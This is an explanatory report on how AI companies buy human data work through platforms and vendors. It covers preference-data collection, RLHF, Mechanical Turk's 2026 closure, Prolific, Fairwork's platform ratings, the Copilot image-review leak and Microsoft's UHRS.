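# Crowdsourced micro-task platforms for AI training data: how the workforce is organised and how workers reach the work

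## How AI companies obtain human judgements, and who stands between them and the worker

Data work is paid human work that produces, labels, checks or rates the data developers use to train and test AI systems. People draw outlines around pedestrians in street photographs, transcribe speech, judge whether a search result answers a query, and compare chatbots' answers. Much of this work is divided into micro-tasks, which are small, standardised tasks that a worker does online in seconds or minutes, usually for a fixed sum each. AI companies rarely employ these workers themselves and instead buy the work through online platforms and outside firms. This trade goes back at least to 2005, when Amazon opened its platform Mechanical Turk. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a March 2026 study by Silva for the Dutch non-profit SOMO, cites almost 500 companies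 in AI data collection and labelling from the business database Crunchbase. The type of intermediary largely determines how workers get access to the work, who sets the pay rate, and who can end the work.

### One comparison, from the order to the model

In August 2024 the chipmaker NVIDIA began to collect human judgements on pairs of chatbot answers, a process described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA took prompts that people had typed into real chatbots and had two different language models, out of a pool of 17, answer each one. After filtering out unsafe material, it passed the pairs to two vendors, which are companies contracted by a client (here NVIDIA) to supply workers or finished data. Scale AI, an American firm, recruited and managed the people who judged general, scientific and programming answers. Translated, a translation company, did the same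 for answers in 13 languages other than English.

Workers read the conversation so far and the two answers, then rated one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or marked neither as valid. They justified their choice in one or two sentences. They could search the web to check facts but were not allowed to use a language model. The science tasks required a relevant degree, and the coding tasks required work experience in software engineering. Three to five people judged each pair independently.

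Scale AI, rather than NVIDIA, set these workers' pay if the arrangement matched the one behind *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier dataset in the series. For that dataset, Scale AI based the rate on the project, the skills it needed and the regional cost of living, and listed it on its own platform. Its support staff also handled pay disputes.

For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in the series, at least two people on the vendor's side reviewed every annotation before NVIDIA ran its own checks. For the 2025 dataset, NVIDIA discarded any pair that at least one worker had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, it kept the three verdicts that agreed most closely, and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points. This left 40,476 comparisons made by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions.

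Comparisons like these are preference data, records of which of two or more AI outputs a person judged better. They enter training through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, lay out in three stages. The developer first trains a language model on prompts with good answers attached. It then trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a numerical score. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer y to a rival answer y′ with probability

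σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices that workers recorded. In the last stage the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The worker's click never reaches the chatbot directly; it shapes the scorer, and the scorer shapes the chatbot.

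Developers also use the same kind of judgement for testing. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the workers it reaches through data work platforms choose between outputs, evaluate safety, and do adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour.

A vendor may also affect the data it supplies. Wang and colleagues noticed that Scale AI's workers tended to give firm verdicts, clustering at "better", while Translated's workers clustered near a tie. They suspect that Scale AI, deliberately or not, trains its workers to give firm verdicts. But the multilingual prompts came from an older and probably easier collection, which could produce the same pattern, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the vendors.

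### The main kinds of data work

*A Typology of AI Data Work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) defines data work as the human labour of preparing data and evaluating models. Labelling is the oldest and simplest part of the preparation. A worker attaches a category, an outline or a transcript to raw material, for example by marking the sentiment of a sentence or the edge of a tumour in a medical scan.

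In search rating, a worker reads a query and judges how well a result serves the person who typed it. These workers are usually called raters, a term that also covers people who judge chatbot output. Microsoft calls its raters judges.

Some workers write instead of judging. They compose example answers for the first training stage or draw up rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a person or another AI system uses to grade answers. Buteau's market commentary, *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, describes the work that surrounds a rubric. Someone must turn a model's weakness into a task, find people qualified to do it, settle contested answers, and return the data in time for the next training run. Buteau expects vendors who can find scarce experts to beat those with the cheapest or largest workforce. This is an opinion rather than a finding, but it is consistent with Wang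 and colleagues' observation that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite owning some of the strongest models.

### Four arrangements

*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, sorts the industry into six business models, largely following Muldoon and colleagues. Four arrangements are enough for the narrower question of who has power over the worker.

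| Arrangement | Who recruits | Who sets pay | Who pays the worker | Who can remove the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open marketplace (Mechanical Turk, Prolific) | The platform; workers sign up themselves | The client, above any minimum the platform imposes | The client, through the platform | The client, from its own tasks; the platform, altogether |
| Client-owned platform with vendor-supplied workers (Microsoft's UHRS) | The vendor | The client prices each task | The vendor | The client, from its system; the vendor, from its workforce |
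| Freelance marketplace (Upwork) | The client, from people who have signed up | Client and worker agree a rate | The client, through the platform | The client ends the contract; the platform can close the account |
| Vendor or outsourcing firm with its own workforce (Scale AI, Mercor, TELUS Digital) | The vendor | The vendor, within what the client pays it | The vendor | The vendor; the client, by ending the project |

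On an open marketplace, any approved client can post tasks directly to any eligible worker, and nobody manages the worker in the usual sense. The client writes the instructions and decides whether the result is good enough. Silva notes that this kind of piecework is risky because workers are paid only if the client approves the work. A freelance marketplace also connects clients and workers directly, but the client chooses a particular person and contracts with them by the hour or by the project. The client therefore knows the worker's name and history, and the worker has some chance to bargain.

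Microsoft runs the software for UHRS, the Universal Human Relevance System, and its staff post the tasks, while vendors such as Appen, Clickworker and OneForma supply the workers. A worker's agreement is with the vendor.

In the last arrangement, the client buys data or hours from a vendor and may never learn a worker's name. Working conditions vary most here. At one end are outsourcing firms, which employ or contract people for longer assignments and manage them directly. GIZ describes the typical version as an office with supervisors, attendance rules and short contracts. At the other end are vendors whose workers log in from home as independent contractors. The law treats these workers as self-employed, so they usually have no minimum wage, paid leave or protection from dismissal.

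The same company can fit more than one row of the table. Silva classes Appen as an outsourcing firm and Scale AI as a crowdwork platform, while GIZ lists Appen with Mechanical Turk among the platforms for independent contractors. Appen supplies workers to UHRS and also staffed a long-running Google project, so it makes more sense to classify the project than the firm. African participants in GIZ's consultations said that when there were several subcontractors in the chain, workers struggled to find out who was responsible for their wages or complaints. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites an investigation in which Kenyan workers on the platform Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI.

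### How much of the network is visible

Silva made the most direct attempt to list the intermediaries. She searched media reports, trade union statements and company publications for five clients (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) and found at least 30 companies that supply them with human data work. She linked 18 to Amazon and 15 each to Google and Microsoft. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, though the location of a company's headquarters is a poor guide to where its workers live.

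Silva used only public information and calls the result "likely incomplete". A link on the list means that somebody reported a relationship, but the list doesn't show how much work passed through it or whether it continues. Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, and Scale AI would not confirm to SOMO that it works for Amazon. Amazon may lead because it uses more suppliers than the others, or only because more of its suppliers have become public. The five clients also exclude OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic says in its system card that it uses data work platforms, but doesn't name them.

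The *Data Work Landscape*, a project of the US advocacy organisation TechEquity, is a public database of labelling firms and their corporate customers. TechEquity's *The hidden workforce behind every AI tool you use* (2026) announced a second version in May 2026. Other researchers have already used the database. Silva uses it to show that firms with American headquarters recruit around the world. Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) reports that Cunyan Ma, an undergraduate, combined existing databases with her own list of the places where labelling firms run delivery centres. Her map links 13 labelling firms to 141 corporate customers and 31 countries.

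Ma does not present the map as comprehensive. It uses delivery centres as a stand-in for workers' locations, so it misses people who do micro-tasks at home. Still, its 141 customers for 13 firms are a useful corrective to Silva's focus on five giants. The buyers also include organisations outside the technology industry. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, lists banking, insurance, healthcare and government agencies, including defence, among the users of such data.

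### Why clients use intermediaries

The NVIDIA case shows some of the reasons. One dataset required more than 6,400 people, made up of speakers of 13 languages, programmers in 14 programming languages and people with science degrees, and they were needed only until the data was collected. Few companies would want to build a recruitment and payroll operation for that. Speed is also a selling point. Amazon advertises Mechanical Turk to its cloud customers as an "on-demand 24×7 workforce", which developers can connect directly to their own software.

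Cost matters at least as much. GIZ reports that technology companies keep their internal data teams small because labour is expensive near headquarters. In the 2023 figures it compares, American contractors earned about $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while Kenyans earned less than $2 for similar work for the same company. The client saves less than this difference in wages because the vendor keeps a share.

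The Global Fairness Initiative's *Informality Accountability and Labor Rights for Data Workers in East Africa* (2026) argues that companies use layers of subcontracting to reach cheap labour while avoiding responsibility for abuses. Silva notes that Google and Meta have both responded to legal claims by saying that their vendors are the responsible employers. She objects that the clients still hold much of the power, because a vendor may get between 14 and 48 per cent of its revenue from one customer. In *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, Ahmad (2026) adds that subcontractors also discipline workers to keep productivity up and resistance down. The arrangement can also hurt subcontractors. Cognizant, a large IT services company, stopped moderating content for Meta in 2020, partly because of bad publicity and partly, in Ahmad's reading, because Meta's control through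 its own work software left Cognizant no way to move into better-paid parts of the business.

The companies respond mostly by citing standards and contracts. Amazon referred SOMO to its supply chain standards, which require suppliers to keep working conditions safe and treat workers with dignity. Appen said its new rates guarantee every contributor at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI stressed that its contributors choose when and how much they work, and said safeguards keep their earnings at or above local minimum wages. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay, and that its procurement contracts contain wellness standards for workers.

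These promises may well be sincere, but outsiders can hardly check them while the vendors' names stay secret. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they had used. Silva looked at how Amazon screens the labelling vendors in its cloud marketplace and found checks on cybersecurity, technology controls and confidentiality agreements, but no sign of any check on labour conditions.

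Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found that this secrecy extends to workers. Some projects ran under nicknames with no client named, and workers often had to sign a non-disclosure agreement when they accepted a task. Developers have an ordinary commercial motive for some of this secrecy, because their data orders reveal what they are working on. Google reportedly left Scale AI in 2025 for that reason, after its rival Meta had agreed to buy 49 per cent of the firm. There is strong evidence that companies outsource for cost and scale, and the court cases show that they use the legal distance outsourcing gives them. It is harder to establish from outside whether they outsource to get that distance.

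### Why nobody knows how many workers there are

Amazon advertises a Mechanical Turk workforce of over 500,000 independent contractors. That figure doesn't show how many of them did a task in the past month, or how many are also registered with other platforms. Reporters who studied the recruitment of the platform Mindrift, writing for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, argue that vendors have a reason to hire in large numbers whether or not they have paid work to offer, because it signals capacity to prospective clients. They call the practice "labor hedging". Mindrift's recruits wait for work in what the company calls a talent pool. One worker told the Pulitzer Center that when a project named Elephant was offered to the pool, everyone interested had to post an elephant emoji, and those who responded too slowly got no work.

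The largest figure in circulation for the number of data workers is 154 to 435 million, which RESET's *“Magic” AI Is Exploiting Data Labour in the Global South* credits to the World Bank. The World Bank's estimate covers all online gig work, including freelance design, translation and programming. *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*, a student report by Ankers Brailsford, makes the same error when it uses the World Bank's percentage to claim that data workers make up over 12 per cent of global labour.

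Even an accurate count of active workers can overstate the labour involved, because many of them do very little. NVIDIA's 40,476 comparisons, at three to five verdicts each, come to between about 121,000 and 202,000 verdicts, an average of 19 to 32 for each of the 6,400 people who took part. If each verdict took ten minutes, which is a guess, the whole dataset would have used 20,000 to 34,000 hours of labour, equivalent to 11 to 19 people working full time for a year at 1,800 hours each. Discarded comparisons and slower workers would raise that number, perhaps several times over, but it would still be far below 6,400.

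## Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific: platforms open to any client

Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best-known open marketplace for micro-tasks for 21 years, until Amazon closed it on 30 September 2026. Prolific, a British rival that began by recruiting participants for academic studies, is still running. It connects clients directly with workers in much the same way, but has more rules about how clients may treat them.

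### How a client bought work on Mechanical Turk

For example, a client that wanted labels for 100 photographs began with a page template and adapted its instructions. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, supplied 29 templates for surveys, image tasks, language tasks and other work. Following Amazon's steps, the client then uploaded a file with one row per photograph, previewed the result and published it. Each row became a separate task, and the 100 tasks formed a batch. If the client wanted five people to label each photograph so that it could compare their answers, the batch contained 500 assignments, each being one worker's attempt at one task.

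The client chose the reward for each assignment and the time allowed for it. Amazon's *How It Works* suggested offering more for urgent work and less for work that could wait. Clients paid in advance by card unless Amazon had agreed to invoice them.

Clients could also restrict who worked on a task. They could limit it to workers in Los Angeles, for example, write their own qualification test, or require that a minimum percentage of a worker's previous work had been accepted. Amazon sold two other kinds of filter. One admitted only "Masters", workers whom Amazon had identified, using statistical models, as producing consistently good results for many clients. The other selected workers by personal characteristics such as age, income, politics, car ownership or left-handedness.

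Amazon charged a fee of 20 per cent of the reward, or 40 per cent if a task went to ten or more workers, with a minimum of one cent per assignment. Masters cost another 5 per cent. The personal filters had fixed prices per assignment, from 5 cents for people with a Facebook account to a dollar for people with basic French or Mandarin. Above the minimum fee, the total for n assignments at a reward of r dollars was

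n × (r × (1 + f) + q),

where f is the percentage fee written as a fraction and q is the price of any personal filter. In one of Amazon's examples, a client puts a single task to 300 women at a dollar each. It pays 300 × (1.40 + 0.50) = $570, of which the women receive $300. In the other, five Masters do each of 100 tasks for 25 cents a time. That comes to 500 × 0.25 × 1.25 = $156.25, and the workers receive $125.

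This pricing suited AI developers better than social scientists. A labelling job usually shows each item to a handful of people, so it stayed under the ten-worker limit, while a survey puts the same questions to hundreds. When Amazon introduced the higher rate in 2015, it told clients that tasks for ten or more workers made up less than 0.3 per cent of the total, according to the psychologists' society SPSP (2015). Academics still protested, and a Stanford laboratory compiled a step-by-step guide to avoiding the extra fee. The minimum fee mattered more for the cheapest labelling, because a client who paid a worker one cent also paid Amazon one cent.

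### Approval and rejection

Clients decided whether to pay by checking the answers against the original data and accepting or rejecting them. AWS showed clients how to sort the results by worker and approve or reject everything one person had done. Clients had up to 30 days to decide, but they could set a shorter period after which the system approved the work automatically. AWS's *Approving and rejecting work* advised them to keep this period as short as possible.

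Under Amazon's *Participation Agreement*, clients were not allowed to reject work "without good cause", but Amazon was not a party to the transaction and had no responsibility for resolving disputes. A worker who thought a rejection unfair could only write to the client, and Amazon warned that some clients did not check their messages every day. Writing also disclosed the worker's name and email address. IEEE Spectrum describes a system that identified workers by numbers instead of names, so the client might not have known the worker's name until then.

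Under the contract, rights in an answer passed to the client as soon as the worker performed the task, and the client owed nothing for answers it rejected. On that wording, a client could reject a set of labels and still own them. The good-cause rule was the worker's protection against this, but Amazon did not undertake to apply it to particular disputes.

### How a worker got in and built a record

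According to Amazon's *FAQs*, a worker registered by giving a name, an email address and a country of residence and accepting the agreement, then waited up to three business days for a decision. The worker then completed a tax questionnaire and an automated identity check. Amazon treated a failed check as final. Workers had to be at least 18, and the contract classed them as independent contractors who could not claim compensation for injury.

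Once admitted, workers saw a list of tasks they qualified for, accepted one and completed it before a timer ran out. Amazon capped the number of tasks a person could do in a day, partly to stop people from running scripts. New workers could not withdraw their earnings for the first ten days. Americans could have their earnings sent to a bank account. Workers elsewhere could take Amazon gift cards, and some could choose a bank transfer instead, but only to an American account.

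Getting an account was easier than getting good work, because many clients checked a worker's approval rate, the share of submissions that earlier clients had accepted. In 2019 the Community Data Science Collective, a group of academic researchers, advised colleagues to require a 95 per cent approval rate and 1,000 approved assignments instead of paying extra for Masters. Newcomers therefore had to get their first 1,000 assignments approved by clients who didn't follow that advice.

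Rejections could also do far more harm than the lost pay. Suppose a worker had 1,000 approvals and no rejections, and one client then rejected 100 of their labels in a single batch, each paying five cents. The worker would lose five dollars, but their approval rate would also fall to 1,000 out of 1,100, or 91 per cent, and they would lose access to every task with a 95 per cent threshold. They would need 900 more approvals without another rejection to get back to 95 per cent.

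*Fair payment*, a guide from the workers' advocacy group Turkopticon, lists other unpaid work. Workers kept records of what clients owed them, and checked their own history before accepting surveys whose clients threatened to reject anyone who took part twice. They also wrote to clients, about half of whom apparently never answered. The guide argues that clients who set stricter entry requirements should generally pay more, which makes sense given how much unpaid effort it took to build a good track record.

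Amazon itself could shut a worker out of the whole platform. Computer Weekly reported on a wave of suspensions over payment accounts that began one August. Turkopticon posted a form asking who had lost access and received 305 responses by the end of the first week of September. A few dozen workers regained their accounts within a couple of weeks. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) blames faulty algorithms for some suspensions and says the security system could ban people for sharing an internet address with a family member. Kauffman did this work full time before becoming an organiser with Turkopticon, so she knows the problems first-hand, but she also campaigns against Amazon.

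### Mechanical Turk's part in machine learning, and its closure

Amazon named Mechanical Turk after an 18th-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, Jeff Bezos called the platform "artificial artificial intelligence". The phrase referred to people doing tasks that computers could not.

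Machine learning researchers used Mechanical Turk to get training data. Workers drew boxes around objects in pictures, for example, and the Allen Institute for AI used the platform to build datasets for teaching its models common-sense knowledge. In 2018, Amazon tried to reposition Mechanical Turk as an annotation tool for AI training within SageMaker, its set of services for building machine learning models, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*.

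On 30 July 2026 Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Mechanical Turk and said it would add no more features, though existing customers could carry on as before. On 25 August the broadcaster CNBC reported that the platform would close. Kauffman says that only a fraction of users saw the yellow banner announcing the closure, and that most of the workers she encountered heard the news from one another. Amazon emailed users on 27 August, just over a month before the closure.

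After the closure on 30 September, clients had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, and the system approved any work they had not reviewed. Amazon promised in its *FAQs* (2026) to refund clients' unspent balances by 30 November. Workers also had until 30 November to check their payment settings, a month longer than Amazon had first allowed. After that, they had to go through customer service. Transaction records remain available until 28 January 2027.

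The closure also affected two other Amazon services. SageMaker Ground Truth helps clients build labelled datasets, and Amazon Augmented AI arranges for people to review a model's output. According to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, Ground Truth let clients choose between Mechanical Turk workers, a vendor and their own staff. Amazon closed both services to new customers in July, without shutting them down, and removed the Mechanical Turk option from both on 30 September. Existing clients that used Ground Truth to reach Mechanical Turk workers must now contract with a vendor or find workers themselves.

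In its closure notice, Amazon says only that it regularly evaluates its "programs, tools, and services" and decided to close Mechanical Turk "following an assessment". In TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), Krista Pawloski of Turkopticon describes a platform in decline, with Amazon apparently investing less in it while competitors gained ground. The article also points to AI systems that can now do many of the simple tasks, and to workers who were using AI to produce their answers.

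The evidence for that last point is a 2023 study by Swiss researchers. TechRepublic cites it for the claim that "as many as" 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models on their tasks, while TechSpot (2026) omits "as many as". The estimate dates from three years before the closure, and Prolific's participants also work at home, where they can use chatbots. Amazon had long worried about automated answers, and its contract banned robots and scripts, but neither outlet says that bots or fraud led it to close the platform.

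Amazon closed Ground Truth and Augmented AI to new customers on the same day as Mechanical Turk, which suggests that it had lost interest in the labelling business as a whole. That would fit Pawloski's account, but Amazon has not confirmed it. Trouble with Mechanical Turk's workers would not explain the decision on Ground Truth, because clients could use that service with their own staff and without the marketplace. Pawloski told CNBC that insurance and travel companies still relied on Mechanical Turk for data work, and that some people still did the work more or less full time.

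### How Prolific differs

Prolific gained some customers from Mechanical Turk's 2015 fee rise. In a collection of tips published by SPSP, one researcher reported that colleagues had switched to Prolific Academic, as it was then called. The researcher said it worked "essentially just like MTurk", except that clients chose their own commission, starting at 10 per cent, and had to pay participants at least £5 an hour. That was below Britain's adult minimum wage at the time, but Mechanical Turk let clients set whatever rate they chose.

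Prolific calls its clients' tasks "studies", a term from its academic origins, and calls its workers "participants". Participants verify their identity and answer screening questions about themselves, and Prolific offers each study to people who match the client's criteria. Participants also hear about suitable studies by email, through a browser extension and in messages on the platform. Mechanical Turk clients could buy similar filters, but workers there usually began by searching through a list of tasks.

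AI work now goes through the same system. According to Prolific, a client uploads a spreadsheet of material, such as product reviews, and the software turns it into a batch of annotation tasks. The client then creates a study that refers to the batch, publishes it and downloads the answers. Participants can receive data-labelling work for an AI developer in the same way as they receive a psychology questionnaire.

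The two platforms differ most in what happens when a client refuses to pay. Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin that rates online work platforms, credits Prolific with a system to ensure workers are paid for all completed work. Its entry on Prolific mentions advance payment by clients and a process for dealing with unfair rejections. Mechanical Turk also took clients' money in advance, but this did little to help workers whose work was rejected.

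Prolific also uses waiting lists, which limit how many people compete for the available studies. A large crowd appeals to clients, but it means more competition among workers for each task. Waiting lists help the workers already admitted, but they keep others out and make access less predictable, because even qualified people may have to wait for a place.

Fairwork lists several improvements that Prolific made between the 2023 and 2025 ratings. Prolific now pays participants for screening assessments, tells them what conduct can lead to disciplinary action, and accepts appeals through a contact form or a support chatbot. It also extended its health and safety guidance to every study. Fairwork cites Prolific as a platform that wrote new rules when it launched services for AI data, but did not award it the point for paying the local minimum wage. A single hourly minimum for all countries, like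 the early £5, could be generous in some countries but less than an employer must legally pay in others.

### The people who compared Copilot's images

A leak in September 2026 showed what some of this AI work involves. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology site 404 Media, describes people who review images made by Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. It draws on internal material, including instruction guides, real users' prompts and pictures, and reviewers' conversations on a message board. According to Cox, "at least hundreds" of people do this work.

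A Copilot user can upload a photograph and ask for a change. The reviewer sees the request, the original and two edited versions, and decides which edit is better. According to TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos* (2026), reviewers consider whether the edit does what the user asked, leaves the rest of the picture alone, has no visible defects and looks good overall. If the user asked for a cup on a table, for example, only the cup should be new. Reviewers were instructed to go with their first impression when in doubt, because human intuition was valued for differences that are "hard to articulate".

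The result is preference data, but NVIDIA's workers had to justify their choices in writing. A gut reaction is quicker to record, and it may be more accurate for pictures, since people often see that an image looks wrong before they can say why. But it gives the client less to check, because there is no written explanation that could reveal a reviewer who clicks at random.

Many of the requests were sexual. Users asked Copilot to enlarge women's breasts, shorten their skirts or put people into sexual positions, and one reviewer told Cox that faces were "always uncensored". Another reviewer opened a set of eight upskirt photographs and asked for an unsafe-content warning. Others reported pro-anorexia images, fetish pictures of characters from children's cartoons, and a prompt that seemed designed to produce a suggestive image of a group of young girls. Reviewers judged how well Copilot had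 carried out each request but had no say in whether it should have. One complained on the message board of having to decide which model had "generated the appropriate bust size".

According to TechSpot's summary of the investigation, Prolific is at least one of the companies hiring people for this work. The leaked material includes guidelines in which Prolific acknowledges that generative AI can expose workers to content researchers did not expect. This does not establish how many of the reviewers Prolific supplied or whether other firms were involved, but it does show that Microsoft got human judgements from outside UHRS, its own rating platform. The internal message board suggests a more lasting arrangement than an ordinary Prolific study, which participants complete once and leave, so the project may have been more like a vendor's managed workforce.

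Prolific did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment. A Microsoft spokesperson said that the company uses customer data as its terms of use describe, including for improvement. The spokesperson was defending Microsoft's right to show the pictures to someone, which is a separate matter from what that person should have to look at and how much warning they should get.

### Fairwork's ratings

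Fairwork scores each platform out of ten, with two points for each of five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A platform can earn the second point only if it has earned the first. On pay, for example, the first point requires that clients cannot avoid paying for completed work and that workers can take their earnings in a national currency. The second requires that workers earn at least their local minimum wage after costs.

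Fairwork's researchers read contracts and policies, ask managers for evidence and survey workers. For the 2025 edition, they rated 16 platforms and used answers from 776 workers in 100 countries, with at most 70 from any one global platform. Fairwork says the survey is meant to reveal common problems and check what the platforms say about themselves, not to be representative.

The Oxford Internet Institute announced the previous scores on 20 July 2023 in *New Oxford Report Sheds Light on Labour Malpractices in the Remote Work* (2023). As of August 2026, Fairwork's most recent global rating of online platforms was the 2025 one.

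| Platform | 2023 | 2025 | What earned the points in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 | 5 | Payment for all completed work; limits on overwork and competition; health and safety; clear terms; freedom to refuse tasks |
| Appen | 3 | 3 | Limits on overwork and competition; health and safety; freedom of association |
| Remotasks (Scale AI) | 1 | 2 | Limits on overwork and competition; health and safety |
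| Upwork | 2 | 1 | Freedom of association |
| Clickworker | 1 | 1 | Payment for all completed work |
| Mechanical Turk | 0 | 0 | None |

The highest score in 2025 was 8. Translated, which NVIDIA used alongside Scale AI, was one of the platforms that received it. A client can evidently buy data for one dataset from vendors near opposite ends of the scale.

Small changes in score between 2023 and 2025 don't mean much, because Fairwork revised its criteria in 2024. In Fairwork (2023), Upwork was among the platforms that could show they paid workers on time for all completed work. It lost that point in 2025, but it is unclear from the published scores whether this was due to a change at Upwork or to the revised criteria.

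A missing point means that Fairwork lacked sufficient evidence to award it, which doesn't prove that the platform breaks the rule. If managers refuse to take part, the researchers have only public documents and the worker survey, so a platform that cooperates has a better chance of a high score. Mechanical Turk's zero for pay, though, is easy to understand from Amazon's own documents. Clients could reject finished work, and workers could not appeal to Amazon. A Nigerian worker told Fairwork that they wished for money in the bank instead of gift cards.

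Scale AI objected that the evaluation of Remotasks was "overly subjective in key areas". It pointed out that it had introduced 30 days' notice of contract changes, a route for appealing against deactivation and an anonymous hotline, and argued that the score did not reflect this progress. Fairwork recorded 11 changes at Remotasks, but the total score rose by only one point, probably mainly because most thresholds are all-or-nothing. For example, the point for clear terms also requires that workers keep their right to take the platform to court, which Fairwork found Remotasks had only partly addressed. All-or-nothing thresholds give little credit for gradual improvement, but they aren't especially subjective. Scale AI's objection is stronger for criteria that depend on words like "reasonable" and "non-arduous", which leave much to the researchers' judgement.

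Other platforms responded more positively to Fairwork. ComeUp, a freelance marketplace whose score rose from 5 to 8, thanked Fairwork for its help. The platform Translated said the process had made it realise that suggesting recent graduates volunteer for experience could look like an invitation to work unpaid.

A more serious weakness is that a platform can gain points by rewriting its policies. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance marketplace, raised its score from 1 to 8 after making 14 changes, mostly to its terms of service. These included an appeal process and mediation for rejected work, yet an Elharefa freelancer interviewed for the same report said the platform had no effective way to resolve disputes. Fairwork itself says someone needs to check how the new rules work in practice. Across all the platforms, 40 per cent of the workers it surveyed did not know they could appeal.

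Prolific's health and safety point raises the same doubt. To earn it, a platform must make sure that workers hear about a job's risks, such as violent content, before they accept the job. Prolific had the point in 2025, but in 2026 reviewers on a project it was hiring for were opening image sets without knowing what was in them.

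## Microsoft's UHRS: how a task is built, assigned and checked

The Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS) is Microsoft's own micro-task platform. In *Ghost Work*, a book about online pieceworkers, Gray and Suri (2019) compare it to Mechanical Turk, but UHRS is closed to outside clients. Workers can reach it only through a vendor.

### From rating search results to a general platform

Microsoft needed human judges to test its search results as soon as MSN Search, the forerunner of Bing, began producing its own in late 2004. According to Search Engine Land's *Yes, Bing Has Human Search Quality Raters*, Microsoft started a judging programme called the Human Relevance System (HRS) soon afterwards. In January 2006, website owners checking their server logs found visits from an internal Microsoft address containing "hrsv3". Search Engine Roundtable guessed in *MSN HRS* (2006) that the letters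 stood for "Human Review System".

It is unclear when UHRS itself began. *Automating Crowdsourcing Tasks in an Industrial Environment* (Kandylas, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) shows that it was in regular use by 2013 and cites a 2012 presentation on it by Rajesh Patel of Bing. The similar names suggest that Microsoft extended HRS to work beyond search, though that is only an inference. Patel's later slides, *Meet the Crowd* (2016), list the kinds of human data Microsoft needed repeatedly and in bulk, including labels for training and measuring machine learning systems, corrections to existing data, recorded speech and survey answers. Patel also observes that the people who order labels want collecting them to be "someone else's problem".

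Many groups inside Microsoft were using UHRS by the time of *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014), a study based on the platform's logs. The search engine was a major user. In *Asking Microsoft for fair treatment of UHRS workers*, a petition that began collecting signatures in December 2017, workers say their other tasks included checking speech recognition for the voice assistant Cortana, replies from the chatbot Zo, routes in Bing Maps and the filter that hides adult search results.

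In the basic search task, judges rate a web page for a given query on a five-point scale. Search Engine Land obtained the 52-page guidelines of March 2012 from a former judge, and Microsoft confirmed that they were current. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), a study of Bing's judges by Microsoft researchers, converts the five ratings into evenly spaced numbers.

| Rating | Share of searchers whose purpose the page should serve | Score |
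|---|---|---|
| Perfect | At least 50 per cent | 100 |
| Excellent | At least 25 per cent | 75 |
| Good | At least 10 per cent | 50 |
| Fair | At least 1 per cent | 25 |
| Bad | Less than 1 per cent | 0 |

A Perfect page must also be the official or definitive one. The home page of the bookseller Barnes & Noble is only Excellent for "buy books", and a query as general as "loans" has no Perfect page. Judges have no data on what searchers wanted, so they have to estimate these percentages by imagining other people's intentions.

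Bing automated most of the work before and after the judging. Kandylas and colleagues describe a tool, BingDAT, that collected search results, formatted them and sent them to UHRS. It then retrieved the judges' answers, removed those it had identified as spam, dealt with disagreements and calculated how relevant the results were. An engineer could schedule this to run daily or weekly and then only had to check a dashboard. Bing also used BingDAT to check a program that detected a rare kind of spam website. Judges looked at every site the program had flagged, and Bing blocked only those they confirmed, because a mistake would have removed a legitimate site from its results.

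### The parts of a task

GitHub user DarinaBalRoitshtain published a glossary that matches UHRS terms to their Mechanical Turk equivalents. It is a personal document, not a Microsoft manual, but most of its terms also appear in Microsoft's papers or in vendors' instructions.

The largest unit is the HITApp, the program that presents one type of task and sets its layout, pay, time limit and entry rules. Its owner, a Microsoft employee or contractor, loads work into it in task groups. The tasks in a group have the same rules and eligible judges, and the group is roughly what Mechanical Turk called a batch. Each task is a set of items, such as 30 pairs of images, where each pair is one item. UHRS calls each item a HIT, short for "human intelligence task", so the HIT is the actual micro-task. One judge's answer to a HIT is a judgment, and several judges can answer the same HIT.

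A judge group determines who can see the work. Owners can also filter judges by location and by how many items they have completed in other HITApps, and how accurately. A good record in one HITApp can therefore give a judge access to others, much as a high approval rate did on Mechanical Turk.

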